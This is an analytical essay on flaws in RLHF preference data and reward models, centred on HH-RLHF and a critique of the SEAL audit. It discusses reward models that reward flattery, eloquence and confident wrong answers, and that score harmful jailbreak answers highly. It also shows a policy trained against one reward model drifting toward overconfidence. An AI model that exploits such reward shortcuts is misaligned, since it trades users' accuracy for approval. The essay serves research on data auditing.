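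Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of annotators who prefer the response in each row to the one in each column.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and all of them prefer B to C. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss on these pooled shares gives scores of about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B first and predicts that 58% of people will prefer B to A, when only 40% do. No set of three scores can reproduce all three shares, because matching both 60% shares would require equal scores for B and C, but everyone prefers B to C.

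If the developers had collected only comparisons between A and B, A would have come first by a margin of 0.41. So the outcome depends on a response that nobody ranks first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that DPO has the same problem, even with unlimited data. In one of its examples, raising a third response's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher.

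In another of their examples, one group of users strongly prefers long summaries, an equally large group strongly prefers short ones, and a third group mildly prefers medium ones. DPO favours medium summaries, although short and long ones both have a higher average value to users. The medium summary wins narrowly, with only about 50.3% of the votes against either alternative. The two leading responses in the sampling example are also almost level. Pooling will probably change the winner mostly in close cases like these, but those are the cases an audit of ambiguous entries examines.

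Comparisons also don't record how much a preference matters to the person who holds it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US government's aid for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to responses that include this information. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but the low-income minority may never learn how to pay for college. The researchers also prove that no method can reliably recover the average value of each response from anonymous comparisons alone, however many there are. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that two-way comparisons are not enough when annotators differ in unrecorded ways, and makes a case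 for three-way comparisons.

Careless slips are less serious. If the hidden context amounts to random noise that is equally large for every response, it shrinks the margins between learned rewards, but under mild conditions the reward model still ranks responses by their average value. This is another reason to find out whether a disagreement comes from slips or from diverging preferences.

HH-RLHF has hidden context by design, because when a reward model is trained on the whole dataset, its input doesn't show whether a worker was judging helpfulness or harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness data, one on the harm data, and one on both. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

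| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful part | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless part | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks. The harmful answer to a jailbreak is often more helpful in a narrow sense, so training on the helpfulness labels raises its score. The researchers propose reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score.

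### Margins on pairs that divide annotators

If reward models learned the best margin for each pair, their margins would be small wherever annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 500 held-out pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained some reward models on the combined verdict for each pair and others on every annotator's label separately. They also had a language model compare the responses and recorded how often it chose a winner instead of a tie.

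The table includes one of the reward models, which learned to predict the annotators' combined score for each response on the 1-to-5 scale.

| Annotators' verdict | Score difference, HelpSteer2 | Model labeller names a winner, MultiPref | Model labeller names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 1.57 | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly saw a tie | 0.86 | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 1.22 | 73.8% | 57.3% |
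| Clashed strongly | 1.34 | 76.0% | 65.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models treat diverging pairs much like agreed ones. That slightly overstates the result for this reward model, whose average score difference on diverging pairs is about halfway between those for ties and for agreed winners. Strong clashes support the conclusion better, because they divide annotators most, yet the model scores the two responses further apart than it does on diverging pairs in general.

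A second test measured whether an auditor could find the strong clashes by looking for small margins. The score is the probability that a strongly clashing pair has a smaller margin than a pair without such a clash, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ordinary reward models, including two large public ones and those trained on every annotator's label, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. This may be partly because small margins also occur on pairs that annotators agree are tied.

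Training on all the labels helps less than the derivation implies it should. The best margin for a two-against-two split is zero when the model has seen the pair's labels, but on a new pair the model has to predict the margin from features of the text. If longer answers won more often than not in training, the model will give a long answer a higher score on a new pair, whether or not people are divided about it. This may explain the smaller benefit, and it fits the eloquence example, but the experiment did not test it.

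Model labellers do not reliably spot these pairs either. On MultiPref, the language model picked a winner as often on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it picked one somewhat less often on diverging pairs, except on strong clashes. When annotators disagreed over whether the assistant should comply with a request or refuse it, the model chose the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When a request was underspecified, responses that answered several readings at once averaged 8.48 out of 10, and those that asked what the user meant averaged 6.94. An auditor who uses a model labeller to settle such pairs may replace the annotators' leanings with the model's.

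### Shortcuts in recent reward models

Machine learning researchers call the general problem "shortcut learning". A model relies on a feature that predicts the labels in its training data but has no necessary connection with the task, and it fails when the feature no longer predicts the right label. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) applies the idea to reward models, with length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as its main examples. *DynaCF* (2026) adds formatting, expressions of confidence and template-like phrases.

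A shortcut can go unnoticed because ordinary test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so it predicts the chosen response in both. Researchers therefore add shortcuts deliberately. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) puts a flattering phrase before 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the HH-RLHF training data. In the test data, the phrase appears equally often in both. If the phrase is added independently to each response, only the chosen response has it in 64% of training pairs and only the rejected one in 4%. Those are odds of 16 to 1, so the best-fitting weight for the phrase is ln 16, or 2.77. A reward model that learned this weight would score an answer with the phrase above a plain one that 90% of annotators prefer, because their preference corresponds to a reward margin of only ln 9, or 2.20.

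Reward models also learn shortcuts that nobody planted in the data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models, including one at the top of a leading benchmark, by comparing wrong answers to school mathematics problems with short and long versions of the right answer. An older model picked the right answer more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, picked the right answer less often when it was long and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with an admission of doubt. When the right answer began with such an admission, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

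These results show that strong reward models still use shortcuts, but not where the shortcuts came from. Ambiguous pairs are one plausible source, since the target feature doesn't predict the label in them and the model can learn to rely on style instead. Shortcuts could equally come from pairs with a clear winner that is also longer or more confident. Separating the two explanations would require training reward models with and without the ambiguous pairs and comparing the weights they give to style.

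Removing a single shortcut may not be enough. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that many different reward functions can explain the same preference data, so a spurious feature may be indistinguishable from a relevant one. They trained a small language model against a public reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. The responses became shorter but also more confident, and the model's accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy. In the eloquence example, a developer who penalized ornate vocabulary might likewise find that the policy still gets its 0.41 through rhythm or a more assured tone.

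## Comparing a reward model with its own training data

An auditor can check what a reward model has learned from its preference labels by scoring the training pairs with the finished model and examining those where it disagrees with the annotators. Revel and colleagues did this for HH-RLHF in *SEAL* and concluded that ambiguous entries account for much of the disagreement.

The comparison used two public reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Both use the DeBERTa v3 large architecture and have 435 million parameters. The earlier model, *Reward model trained from human feedback*, was trained on three datasets of web answers, summaries and synthetic instructions. The later one, *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2*, was also trained on HH-RLHF. Comparing their scores shows roughly what HH-RLHF changed, though the two are separate releases and may differ in other ways.

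### Labelling every response

GPT-4 Turbo labelled 321,600 texts, each a conversation ending in one of the two responses, for 19 features. The two target features were whether the last response was helpful and whether it was harmless. The researchers classed the other 17 as spoiler features. Most were yes-or-no questions, because GPT-4 Turbo gave inconsistent answers on a scale from 1 to 3.

The name "spoiler" fits some of the 17 spoiler features only loosely. One is honesty, although Anthropic had asked its workers to choose the more helpful and honest reply. Others are insults and breaches of privacy, which are forms of harm. A reward model that responds strongly to a spoiler feature is therefore not always at fault.

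Length is missing from the list, which the researchers drew up by reading examples and revising their prompt. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search that needs no such list. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences, nine of the top ten features in one subset concerned properties such as length and formatting rather than particular words. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161.

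Revel and colleagues checked GPT-4 Turbo's labels by having two small open models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, relabel 1% of the data. Their labels agreed closely with GPT-4 Turbo's on harmlessness and coherence, and somewhat less on helpfulness. On sentiment and eloquence, the labels were in some cases uncorrelated. The paper's findings about spoilers depend mostly on these two style features.

Much of the high agreement on harmlessness could be due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo called 94% of chosen responses and 90% of rejected ones harmless, and two labellers who each called 92% of responses harmless would agree on about 85% by chance. GPT-4 Turbo may also have been lenient. Even if all the chosen responses it called harmful were in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which is about 27% of the data, it would still have passed nearly four-fifths of the chosen responses there. Chehbouni and colleagues,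 judging by hand and perhaps by a stricter standard, had found only a small share of them acceptable.

### Feature imprint

The next step is to regress the rewards on the features. For each response:

reward = pair constant + sum of [β × feature] + error

Here a feature is 1 if the response has it and 0 if not, except for sentiment, which is negative, neutral or positive. The pair constant absorbs whatever the two responses share, chiefly the conversation before them. Subtracting the equation for the rejected response from the one for the chosen response removes it:

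reward margin = sum of [β × (feature in chosen − feature in rejected)] + error

The coefficient β is the feature imprint. Only pairs whose responses differ in a feature help estimate its imprint. The table lists some of the paper's 15 imprints.

| Feature | Before HH-RLHF | After HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Sentiment, per step | 0.59 | 0.77 |
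| Refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Breaks privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 |

The change in harmlessness is by far the largest. The earlier model scored harmless responses lower than harmful ones whose other labels were the same, and the later model scores them about two points higher. Training on HH-RLHF evidently had the effect Anthropic intended on this feature.

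Style can still outweigh harmlessness. If a harmful response is eloquent and positive, a harmless one is plain and negative, and all other labels are equal, the harmful response scores about 0.26 higher. Its eloquence adds 0.81 and the two-step difference in sentiment adds 1.53, for a total of 2.35 (the components are rounded). If the harmless response is also a refusal, it gains 0.61 and scores 0.35 higher than the harmful one.

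The preference for eloquence existed before training on HH-RLHF, and its imprint was larger then, so the earlier datasets or the base model must have supplied much of it. In HH-RLHF, 32% of chosen responses are eloquent, compared with 27% of rejected ones, which may have helped keep the imprint positive. Sentiment is a better candidate for a preference learned accidentally from HH-RLHF, because its imprint grew during that training.

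An imprint does not measure the effect of changing one feature. Most coherent responses are also helpful, so the coefficient for coherence depends heavily on unusual cases, such as a coherent reply that doesn't help. The coefficient is negative, but that hardly means the reward model gives answers lower scores for being coherent.

Unmeasured features cause a more serious problem. In an example from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), negative texts also contain more typos, so comparing texts by sentiment partly measures the effect of typos. The regression in *SEAL* adjusts for the features on its list but not for typos or length. If eloquent responses are usually longer, some of the 0.81 may be a reward for length.

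A correlation between length and reward may not come from the preference labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained small reward models on HH-RLHF, including one from the DeBERTa v3 family, after swapping a random share of the labels. The correlation was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped, which leaves nothing to learn from the labels.

One coefficient happens to test how consistently GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the quality of the human's vocabulary. The human's messages are normally identical in both texts of a pair, so this judgement should cancel out of the margin, but its imprint is 0.21, with a standard error of 0.02. Unless the earlier conversation differs in some pairs, GPT-4 Turbo must have judged the same messages differently depending on the response that followed. Its judgement of a response may have affected other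 labels too.

Revel and colleagues also measure how far training moved each pair. They plot its two rewards as a point on a plane and take the angle, seen from the origin, between the point before training and the point after. They then regress this "reward shift" on the features of both responses:

angle = sum of [βc × feature in chosen + βr × feature in rejected] + error

A harmless chosen response is associated with a shift of about +8 degrees and a harmless rejected one with about −9, which is consistent with the larger imprint. However, the angle is a poor measure because it depends on the reward scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. If a pair's scores change from 1 and 0 to 2 and 0, the angle is zero. Adding 10 to all four scores makes the angle about 2.5 degrees, but the margin still doubles from 1 to 2. Auditors can use the change in margin instead.

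### Counting the pairs that the model contradicts

Revel and colleagues call a pair aligned if the reward model scores the chosen response higher. In HH-RLHF, 57% of pairs were aligned under the earlier model and 74% under the later one. They call the remaining 26% alignment resistance.

To see who might be right about these pairs, they derived a preference from GPT-4 Turbo's labels. The derived preference favors a response that is better on one target feature and no worse on the other, and it is a tie if the two responses have the same labels on both features. The table's shares include ties, but its agreement rates do not.

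| After training on HH-RLHF | Share of all pairs | Labeller agrees with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Became aligned | 26% | 74% |
| Stayed aligned | 48% | 86% |
| Stayed misaligned | 18% | 34% |
| Reversed: aligned before, misaligned after | 8% | 47% |

The reversals are less alarming than they sound. Training on these labels seems to have made the model worse on them, but the earlier model was not far above chance, so many of its correct rankings must have been luck. If the two models' rankings were unrelated, 15% of pairs would have reversed (0.57 × 0.26), about twice the actual figure.

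On the pairs that stayed misaligned, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the reward model rather than the human in two thirds of the cases where it picked one response over the other.

The paper's abstract describes the 26% as the resistance "in portions of the dataset where LM-labelers disagreed with human preferences", but in the body it is the share of all pairs. This matters because resistance is much more common where the labeller disagrees with the human. If the labeller's ties are equally common in all four groups, the table implies that the reward model contradicts the human on about 54% of the pairs where the labeller also does, and on 14% of the pairs where the labeller agrees with the human.

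The paper also gives conflicting rules for deriving a preference when one response is more helpful and the other more harmless. In its decision table the more helpful response wins, but a footnote describes the opposite. If the researchers followed the table, the labeller ranks a useful answer to a dangerous request above a safe refusal, even in the part of the data where workers were judging harm. Some of its disagreements with the humans would then come from the rule. Under the sorting procedure for ambiguous pairs, these are conflicts of values, and neither label is wrong.

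Two other figures in the paper are probably mistakes. The paper gives a resistance of 49% on the web answers and 66% on the summaries, and attributes a "small discrepancy" with OpenAssistant's results to how the text was processed. OpenAssistant reports accuracies of 61.57% and 71.47%, which would make resistance 38% and 29%. Resistance of 66% would mean the model did far worse than chance on a kind of data it had trained on.

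### Which features go with resistance

A further regression relates resistance to the features of the two responses:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + sum of [ρc × feature in chosen + ρr × feature in rejected] + error

The paper defines p as the probability that the pair is aligned, but the signs of the coefficients make sense only if p is the probability that it is misaligned. The coefficients for eloquence, harmlessness and refusal are 0.117, 0.114 and 0.135 in the rejected response, and −0.084, −0.091 and −0.115 in the chosen one. So the reward model's ranking tends to contradict the label when the rejected response looks good or the chosen one looks bad.

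The size of these effects depends on which type of regression produced the coefficients. Revel and colleagues present the equation as a logistic regression, in which a coefficient of 0.117 would multiply the odds of misalignment by 1.12 and raise a 26% chance to about 28%. However, a logistic regression on 160,800 pairs can't estimate the coefficient of a yes-or-no feature with a standard error below 4/√160,800, or about 0.010, and the paper reports 0.003 for eloquence. That value fits an ordinary linear regression, in which 0.117 means 11.7 percentage points and would raise a 26% chance to about 38%. If the regression was linear, the effects are several times larger than they would be under the paper's logistic interpretation.

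### Rewriting the responses

The last step tests whether the reward model keeps its rankings when the wording changes but the meaning does not. The researchers had Mistral 7B rewrite a random 1% of the pairs, about 1,600, telling it to change only vocabulary and grammar and to keep anything toxic. They labelled the new texts for helpfulness, harmlessness, coherence, eloquence and sentiment, and kept those whose labels for the two target features had not changed. The reward model agreed with the human on 71% of the rewritten pairs, three percentage points lower than before.

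To find out which changes mattered, they fitted one more equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + sum of [π × change in feature] + error

Here p is the probability that a pair was aligned before the rewrite and misaligned after it. Gaining and losing a feature have separate coefficients, as do the chosen and rejected responses. Only two of the twelve coefficients are statistically significant. Misalignment was more likely when the chosen response became less positive (0.117) and when the rejected response became more positive (0.098). The paper's text attributes the second effect to chosen responses, which would mean that changing their tone in either direction made misalignment more likely, but its results table shows the effect for rejected responses. If the table is correct, both results agree with the positive imprint of sentiment, meaning that a more positive tone raises a response's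 reward.

The paper gives these effects as odds ratios of 1.13 and 1.12, but the standard errors are again too small for a logistic regression. The effects are probably increases of about 12 and 10 percentage points. Changes in eloquence had no significant effect, even though eloquence had an imprint of 0.81. The sample may have been too small, or the eloquence labels too unstable, to reveal one.

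A single rewrite also changes more than the intended feature. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whichever feature it was supposed to change. They therefore rewrite each response twice. To measure the effect of sentiment, for example, they have a language model make a positive response negative and then make the result positive again. They estimate the effect as the reward of the second rewrite minus the reward of the first. Both texts have had their typos corrected, so the effect of the corrections on the reward cancels out. This works if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and change the reward by the same amount in both texts.

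They tried this on HH-RLHF responses with a different reward model. If the rewrites had changed only sentiment, reversing the change with a second rewrite would have restored the original rewards. But the distribution of rewards after both rewrites differed from the original. So some of the misalignment that *SEAL* attributes to tone could come from other edits Mistral made while changing the tone.

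Large reward models are also sensitive to wording. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of change, from paraphrases to typos, to the pairs in an earlier version of RewardBench. It tested ten leading reward models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters and found large drops in accuracy across model types and sizes. A separate model, trained for the paper in the standard way, lost about 5 points on paraphrased chat pairs and 12 on paraphrased safety pairs. Most of these pairs have a clear winner, so a reward model can fail a rewriting test even when the pairs it ranks are unambiguous.

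### The argument for ambiguity

Revel and colleagues suggest three sources of resistance: confusion within HH-RLHF, inconsistency between HH-RLHF and the other training datasets, and a mismatch with what the base model had learned earlier. They consider the first a significant contributor. In the version of the abstract on the journal's website, they make the stronger claim that misalignment "stems from confusing entries". They base their case on three observations.

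GPT-4 Turbo gave both responses the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of pairs. When two responses tie on both features, style can decide which one is preferred, so a high share of ties could plausibly add noise to the preference data. But many ties would occur by chance, because GPT-4 Turbo labelled about 78% of chosen and 70% of rejected responses as helpful, and most of both as harmless. At these rates, two unrelated responses would tie on both features 52% of the time. The responses in a pair are therefore more alike than unrelated responses, but less alike than the 73% alone suggests.

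The figure also describes all pairs, 73% of which are ties. If the reward model contradicted the human equally often on tied and untied pairs, 73% of the contradictions would involve ties anyway. Ties help explain the contradictions only if the model contradicts the human more often on tied pairs, so an auditor should compute the contradiction rate separately for tied and untied pairs.

The second observation is that the two rewards in a pair are usually similar, since the pairs cluster around the diagonal when one reward is plotted against the other. However, clear preferences can look small on this plot, because rewards range from −8.5 to 6.2 and the conversation that both responses follow can raise or lower both scores together. A pair with scores of −3 and −5 lies fairly close to the diagonal, but its margin of 2 amounts to a clear preference. The margins would be better evidence than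 the plot.

The third is the finding that "good" rejected and "bad" chosen responses predict resistance. This partly restates the imprints, because a model that rewards eloquence will give an eloquent rejected response a higher score. The finding also fits mislabelled entries better than ambiguous ones. If the rejected response is more harmless and no less helpful, it is the better response by the criteria, and the label is wrong unless the annotator noticed something that GPT-4 Turbo missed.

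Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) provide better support in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They measured how similar the responses in each pair were by comparing their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. HH-RLHF had many more similar pairs than UltraFeedback, another popular dataset. This measure doesn't depend on GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of helpfulness. They also swapped some of the labels in four datasets before training. As they swapped a larger share, predictions for HH-RLHF and one other dataset fell towards 50% faster than predictions for the other two, which suggests that the original HH-RLHF labels were already noisier. The test can't distinguish wrong labels from arbitrary ones.

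### A weak model

The reward model's accuracy was 74% on its training data and, according to OpenAssistant, 69.25% on held-out HH-RLHF pairs. The small gap suggests that the model memorized few of the labels, whether right or wrong. It may have been too small to learn the patterns in them.

A larger model would probably do better. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy on their helpfulness and harmlessness data rose steadily as reward models grew from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to clean the mixed HH-RLHF test set, and on the cleaned version a reward model with 34 billion parameters reached 80%, compared with 78% for one of the same family with 7 billion. But larger models don't always score higher. A larger model of an older DeBERTa generation got only 66.74% on OpenAssistant's test.

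Noise in the labels also limits how often any reward model can match them. If mistakes explain all of the disagreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers, a perfect reward model would match about 75% of the labels. If toss-ups explain all of it, a perfect model would match about 63%. OpenAssistant's model is within or close to this range, so label noise could explain nearly all of the 26%. The true limit is probably higher, since the pairs that the researchers checked may have been unusually hard.

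Wu found even lower agreement, with 50 new annotators matching the HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. Since a small reward model can predict 69% of held-out labels, some of that disagreement probably came from the new annotators. They also failed to object in 91% of cases when Wu secretly swapped in the response they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

Ambiguous data may also harm small reward models more than large ones. Shen and colleagues trained reward models either on random pairs or on an equal number of pairs with dissimilar responses. The dissimilar pairs often helped a model with 350 million parameters, but made little difference to those with a billion or more. The model in *SEAL* is close in size to the 350-million-parameter model, so near-ties may have reduced its accuracy more than they would reduce a larger model's.

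Still, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the humans on 86% of the pairs that stayed aligned and 34% of those that stayed misaligned. If the reward model were merely weak, its errors should be unrelated to label quality, and the two rates should be about the same.

An audit of the HH-RLHF training data supports the idea that models resist some labels because the rest of the data contradicts them. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports 3,873 records whose labels go against the pattern in similar pairs, and an arbitrator confirmed each one. In DPO training, the loss on these records rose well above ln 2, its value at a margin of zero, while the model kept improving on clean records. But these records make up only about 2.4% of the training pairs, so they can explain only a small part of a 26% resistance rate.

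### A bias that both models share

The labeller's agreement with the reward model is evidence against the human labels only if the two models don't make the same mistakes. Revel and colleagues stress that developers trained them independently, but also suggest that they share a "latent representation" of helpfulness and harmlessness. Both models learned from large collections of text before their preference training, and the researchers had no access to those collections.

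The reward model and GPT-4 Turbo could share a bias toward eloquence. OpenAssistant's model rewarded eloquence even before it was trained on HH-RLHF. If GPT-4 Turbo tends to label eloquent responses as helpful, an eloquent but misleading answer would get both a high reward and a "helpful" label. Both would then wrongly suggest that an annotator who rejected the answer for good reason had made a mistake. The odd result for the human's vocabulary suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's labels do influence one another in this way.

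New human judgements of the resisted pairs could distinguish between these explanations, provided that the judges don't see the original labels or the rewards. If most judges agree with the original annotator, the two models probably share a bias. If most agree with the models instead, that would suggest the label is wrong, and an even split would suggest the pair is ambiguous. Revel and colleagues mention manual checks in which the two responses were often indistinguishable, but they give no counts.

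These results date from 2024, and both the reward models and the labeller are now old. A developer who repeats the procedure today should expect different imprints and a different rate of resistance, since both depend on the reward model as well as the data. The rate is also an insensitive measure of damage. In Wu's experiments, swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but the DeBERTa model's average margin had halved when 16% were wrong. An auditor who tracks margins as well as the number of contradicted pairs will notice such damage sooner.

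## Finding suspect pairs automatically

HH-RLHF has 160,800 pairs, too many to read by hand, so an auditor needs a program to shortlist the suspect ones. The program could sort pairs by one reward model's margin, but the shortlist would then depend on that model's weaknesses. Researchers have tried at least three alternatives. Ensemble voting compares each label with the margins of several reward models, neighbour contradiction compares it with the labels of similar pairs, and influence functions compare it with a small set of pairs that the auditor trusts.

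All three methods rank pairs by how out of place their labels look. The label on an ambiguous pair may not look out of place, so a method can be good at finding wrong labels but poor at finding ambiguous pairs.

### Ensemble voting

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduced the earliest of the three methods in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* and applied it to HH-RLHF in four steps.

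1. Set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation.
2. Train ten reward models on the rest, giving each model the pairs in a different random order.
3. Score both responses in every pair with every model, which gives ten margins per pair.
4. Calculate the mean and the spread (standard deviation) of the ten margins, and sort the pairs by the mean.

mean: μ = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₀) / 10

spread: σ = √[((m₁ − μ)² + … + (m₁₀ − μ)²) / 10]

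A strongly negative mean suggests a wrong label, and a mean near zero suggests that the models can't tell the responses apart. The researchers give an example of each, as well as an example of a clear preference.

| Request | Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | "That's a tough one." | A paragraph of study advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |
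| Help with an outdoor running routine | Asks what kind of running | Asks what kind of program | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
| A singer's home address | Refuses | Gives an address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin of −5.86 gives the human's choice a probability of about 0.3%. That label looks wrong, since the chosen reply has no obvious advantage. The two replies about running are nearly tied. Most pairs are less clear-cut than these. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative mean, and many others had a mean only slightly above zero.

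The spread was smallest for the near-tie about running, though one might expect it to be largest on ambiguous pairs. When Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs into 20 groups by mean margin, the spread was steady in the middle and rose at both ends. The ten models consistently gave near-ties small margins, but varied more in how large they made the big margins.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) seems to contradict this, since it found that high variance across an ensemble did mark the pairs that were hard to judge. The researchers trained five preference models on separate parts of the UltraFeedback dataset, with labels from a synthetic oracle, a program whose verdicts count as correct by definition. On new prompts, the ensemble matched the oracle on 92.0% of pairs in the lowest-variance tenth and 59.4% of pairs in the highest-variance tenth.

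The difference in units probably explains much of this. These models predict probabilities, whereas the spread in HH-RLHF is measured in margins. A spread of 0.99 around a margin of 9.16 changes the predicted probability by only about 0.0001, while a spread of 0.22 around a margin of zero changes it by about 0.055, roughly 500 times as much. An auditor who wants to use the spread to find hard pairs should convert each margin to a probability before computing the spread.

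To check the ranking, Wang and colleagues sorted the validation pairs into groups of 500 by mean margin and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16.4% of the pairs in the lowest group, 54.4% in a group near zero and 95.6% in the highest. The ten models had not trained on these pairs, so these rates are fairly good evidence that a very low mean indicates a wrong label, unless GPT-4 and the reward models share a bias.

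The 54.4% is harder to interpret because it could come from 500 toss-ups or from 500 difficult pairs that have a right answer but are mislabeled about half the time. Someone has to read pairs from the middle of the ranking to find out which.

### Retraining on each tenth

Wang and colleagues also divided the training pairs into ten equal groups by mean margin, trained a new reward model on each group alone, and measured each model's accuracy on the validation set.

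| Pairs, from lowest to highest mean margin | Result of training on each tenth alone |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | Worse than guessing |
| Next fifth | About 50%, the same as guessing |
| Remaining three fifths | Clearly better than guessing |

Training on the lowest fifth harmed the model, and it learned nothing from the next fifth. The highest tenth was not the best to train on either. The training loss on it quickly fell to almost zero, and the researchers suspect the model had learned surface patterns.

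They call the three bands incorrect, ambiguous and normal data. The experimental results don't fully support these names, because sorting the pairs by margin itself produces part of the result. In the earlier example of 400 equally harmless pairs, the trained reward models would have a margin of 0.41 on the 240 pairs where annotators chose the more eloquent response and −0.41 on the other 160. A new model trained on only those 160 would learn to prefer plain responses. It would match the same annotators on just 40% of new pairs, which is worse than guessing, even though none of the 160 labels is wrong.

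Flipping the labels in the lowest fifth improved the retrained models' accuracy, but it would do so in the eloquence example too. The size of the margin is a better guide to whether a label is wrong. A difference in taste could easily produce a margin of −0.41 but is unlikely to produce one of −5.86. An auditor can be fairly confident that pairs far below zero are mislabeled, but should read a sample of those just below zero before calling them errors.

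### Models scoring their own training data

The method is circular because the ten models were trained on the same labels they are used to check. If a model memorizes a wrong label, the pair gets a positive margin and drops off the shortlist.

Wang and colleagues limited this problem by training for only one pass through the data. During the first pass, training and validation accuracy rose at nearly the same rate. In later passes, training accuracy kept rising, but validation accuracy stalled or fell. An auditor who trained for several passes would therefore find fewer suspect pairs.

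A safer design is to split the pairs in half at random, train a model on each half, and use it to score only the other half. Five splits take ten training runs and give every pair five margins from models that were not trained on its label. The models would be somewhat less accurate because each trains on only half the data.

Splitting the data doesn't help with mistakes that many annotators share. If most annotators favour longer answers, every model will learn to do the same, and a label that wrongly favours a long answer will get a clearly positive margin. Ten models with the same architecture and data may be little more informative than one, and the spread between them can be small even when they are wrong.

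Reward models trained elsewhere are more independent than models trained on the dataset being audited. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared an ensemble of eight models trained on the dataset with a committee of six public reward models. The committee flags a pair when more than half of its members score the rejected response higher. On all four datasets tested, removing the pairs flagged by the committee gave the final policy a higher average reward than removing those flagged by the ensemble. However, the policies were scored by another public reward model, which may rate responses similarly to the committee.

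The committee flagged some ambiguous pairs as well as wrong labels. Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no product data. They also suggest that the committee is more likely than a single model labeller to remove pairs of equally harmful responses, because its votes on them are mixed, while a single labeller has to pick one response and keeps about half of such pairs.

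The voting rule doesn't obviously have that effect. If six members each chose by coin flip, at least four would vote against the label only 34% of the time, compared with 50% for a single coin flip. Looking for split votes makes more sense as a way to find ambiguity. A rule that flags every 3–3 or 4–2 vote, in either direction, would catch 78% of pure toss-ups. It would also flag 11% of pairs on which each member has a 90% chance of picking the better response. Both figures assume that the members err independently, which public reward models probably don't.

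With several labels per pair, an ensemble can also estimate how much people disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits a small group of reward models so that the share of models preferring a response matches the share of annotators who do. On new prompts, two to four models often matched the annotators noticeably better than an ideal single model that always picks the majority's choice. That baseline is weak, since it can only predict unanimous votes. Still, an even split in such an ensemble suggests diverging preferences, which ordinary reward margins failed to reveal in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Using this method on HH-RLHF would first require collecting the extra labels.

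### Neighbour contradiction

*First-Order In-Context Shapley*, published in July 2026, looks for labels that clash with those of similar pairs. It doesn't require training a model.

1. Find the 15 pairs whose prompts are most similar to this one, using embeddings.
2. Show a language model the conversation and the two responses in random order, and record the probability it gives to the human's choice.
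3. Do this again 15 times, each time putting one neighbour and its human label in front as an example.
4. Average the changes in log-probability, and compare the result with the neighbours' own averages.
5. Take the pairs with the most extreme scores. Give each one to a stronger model labeller, called the arbitrator, together with the neighbour that lowered its probability most. The arbitrator decides whether either label is wrong.

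For a pair i and its neighbour j:

shift: Δ(i, j) = ln P(label of i, given j as an example) − ln P(label of i)

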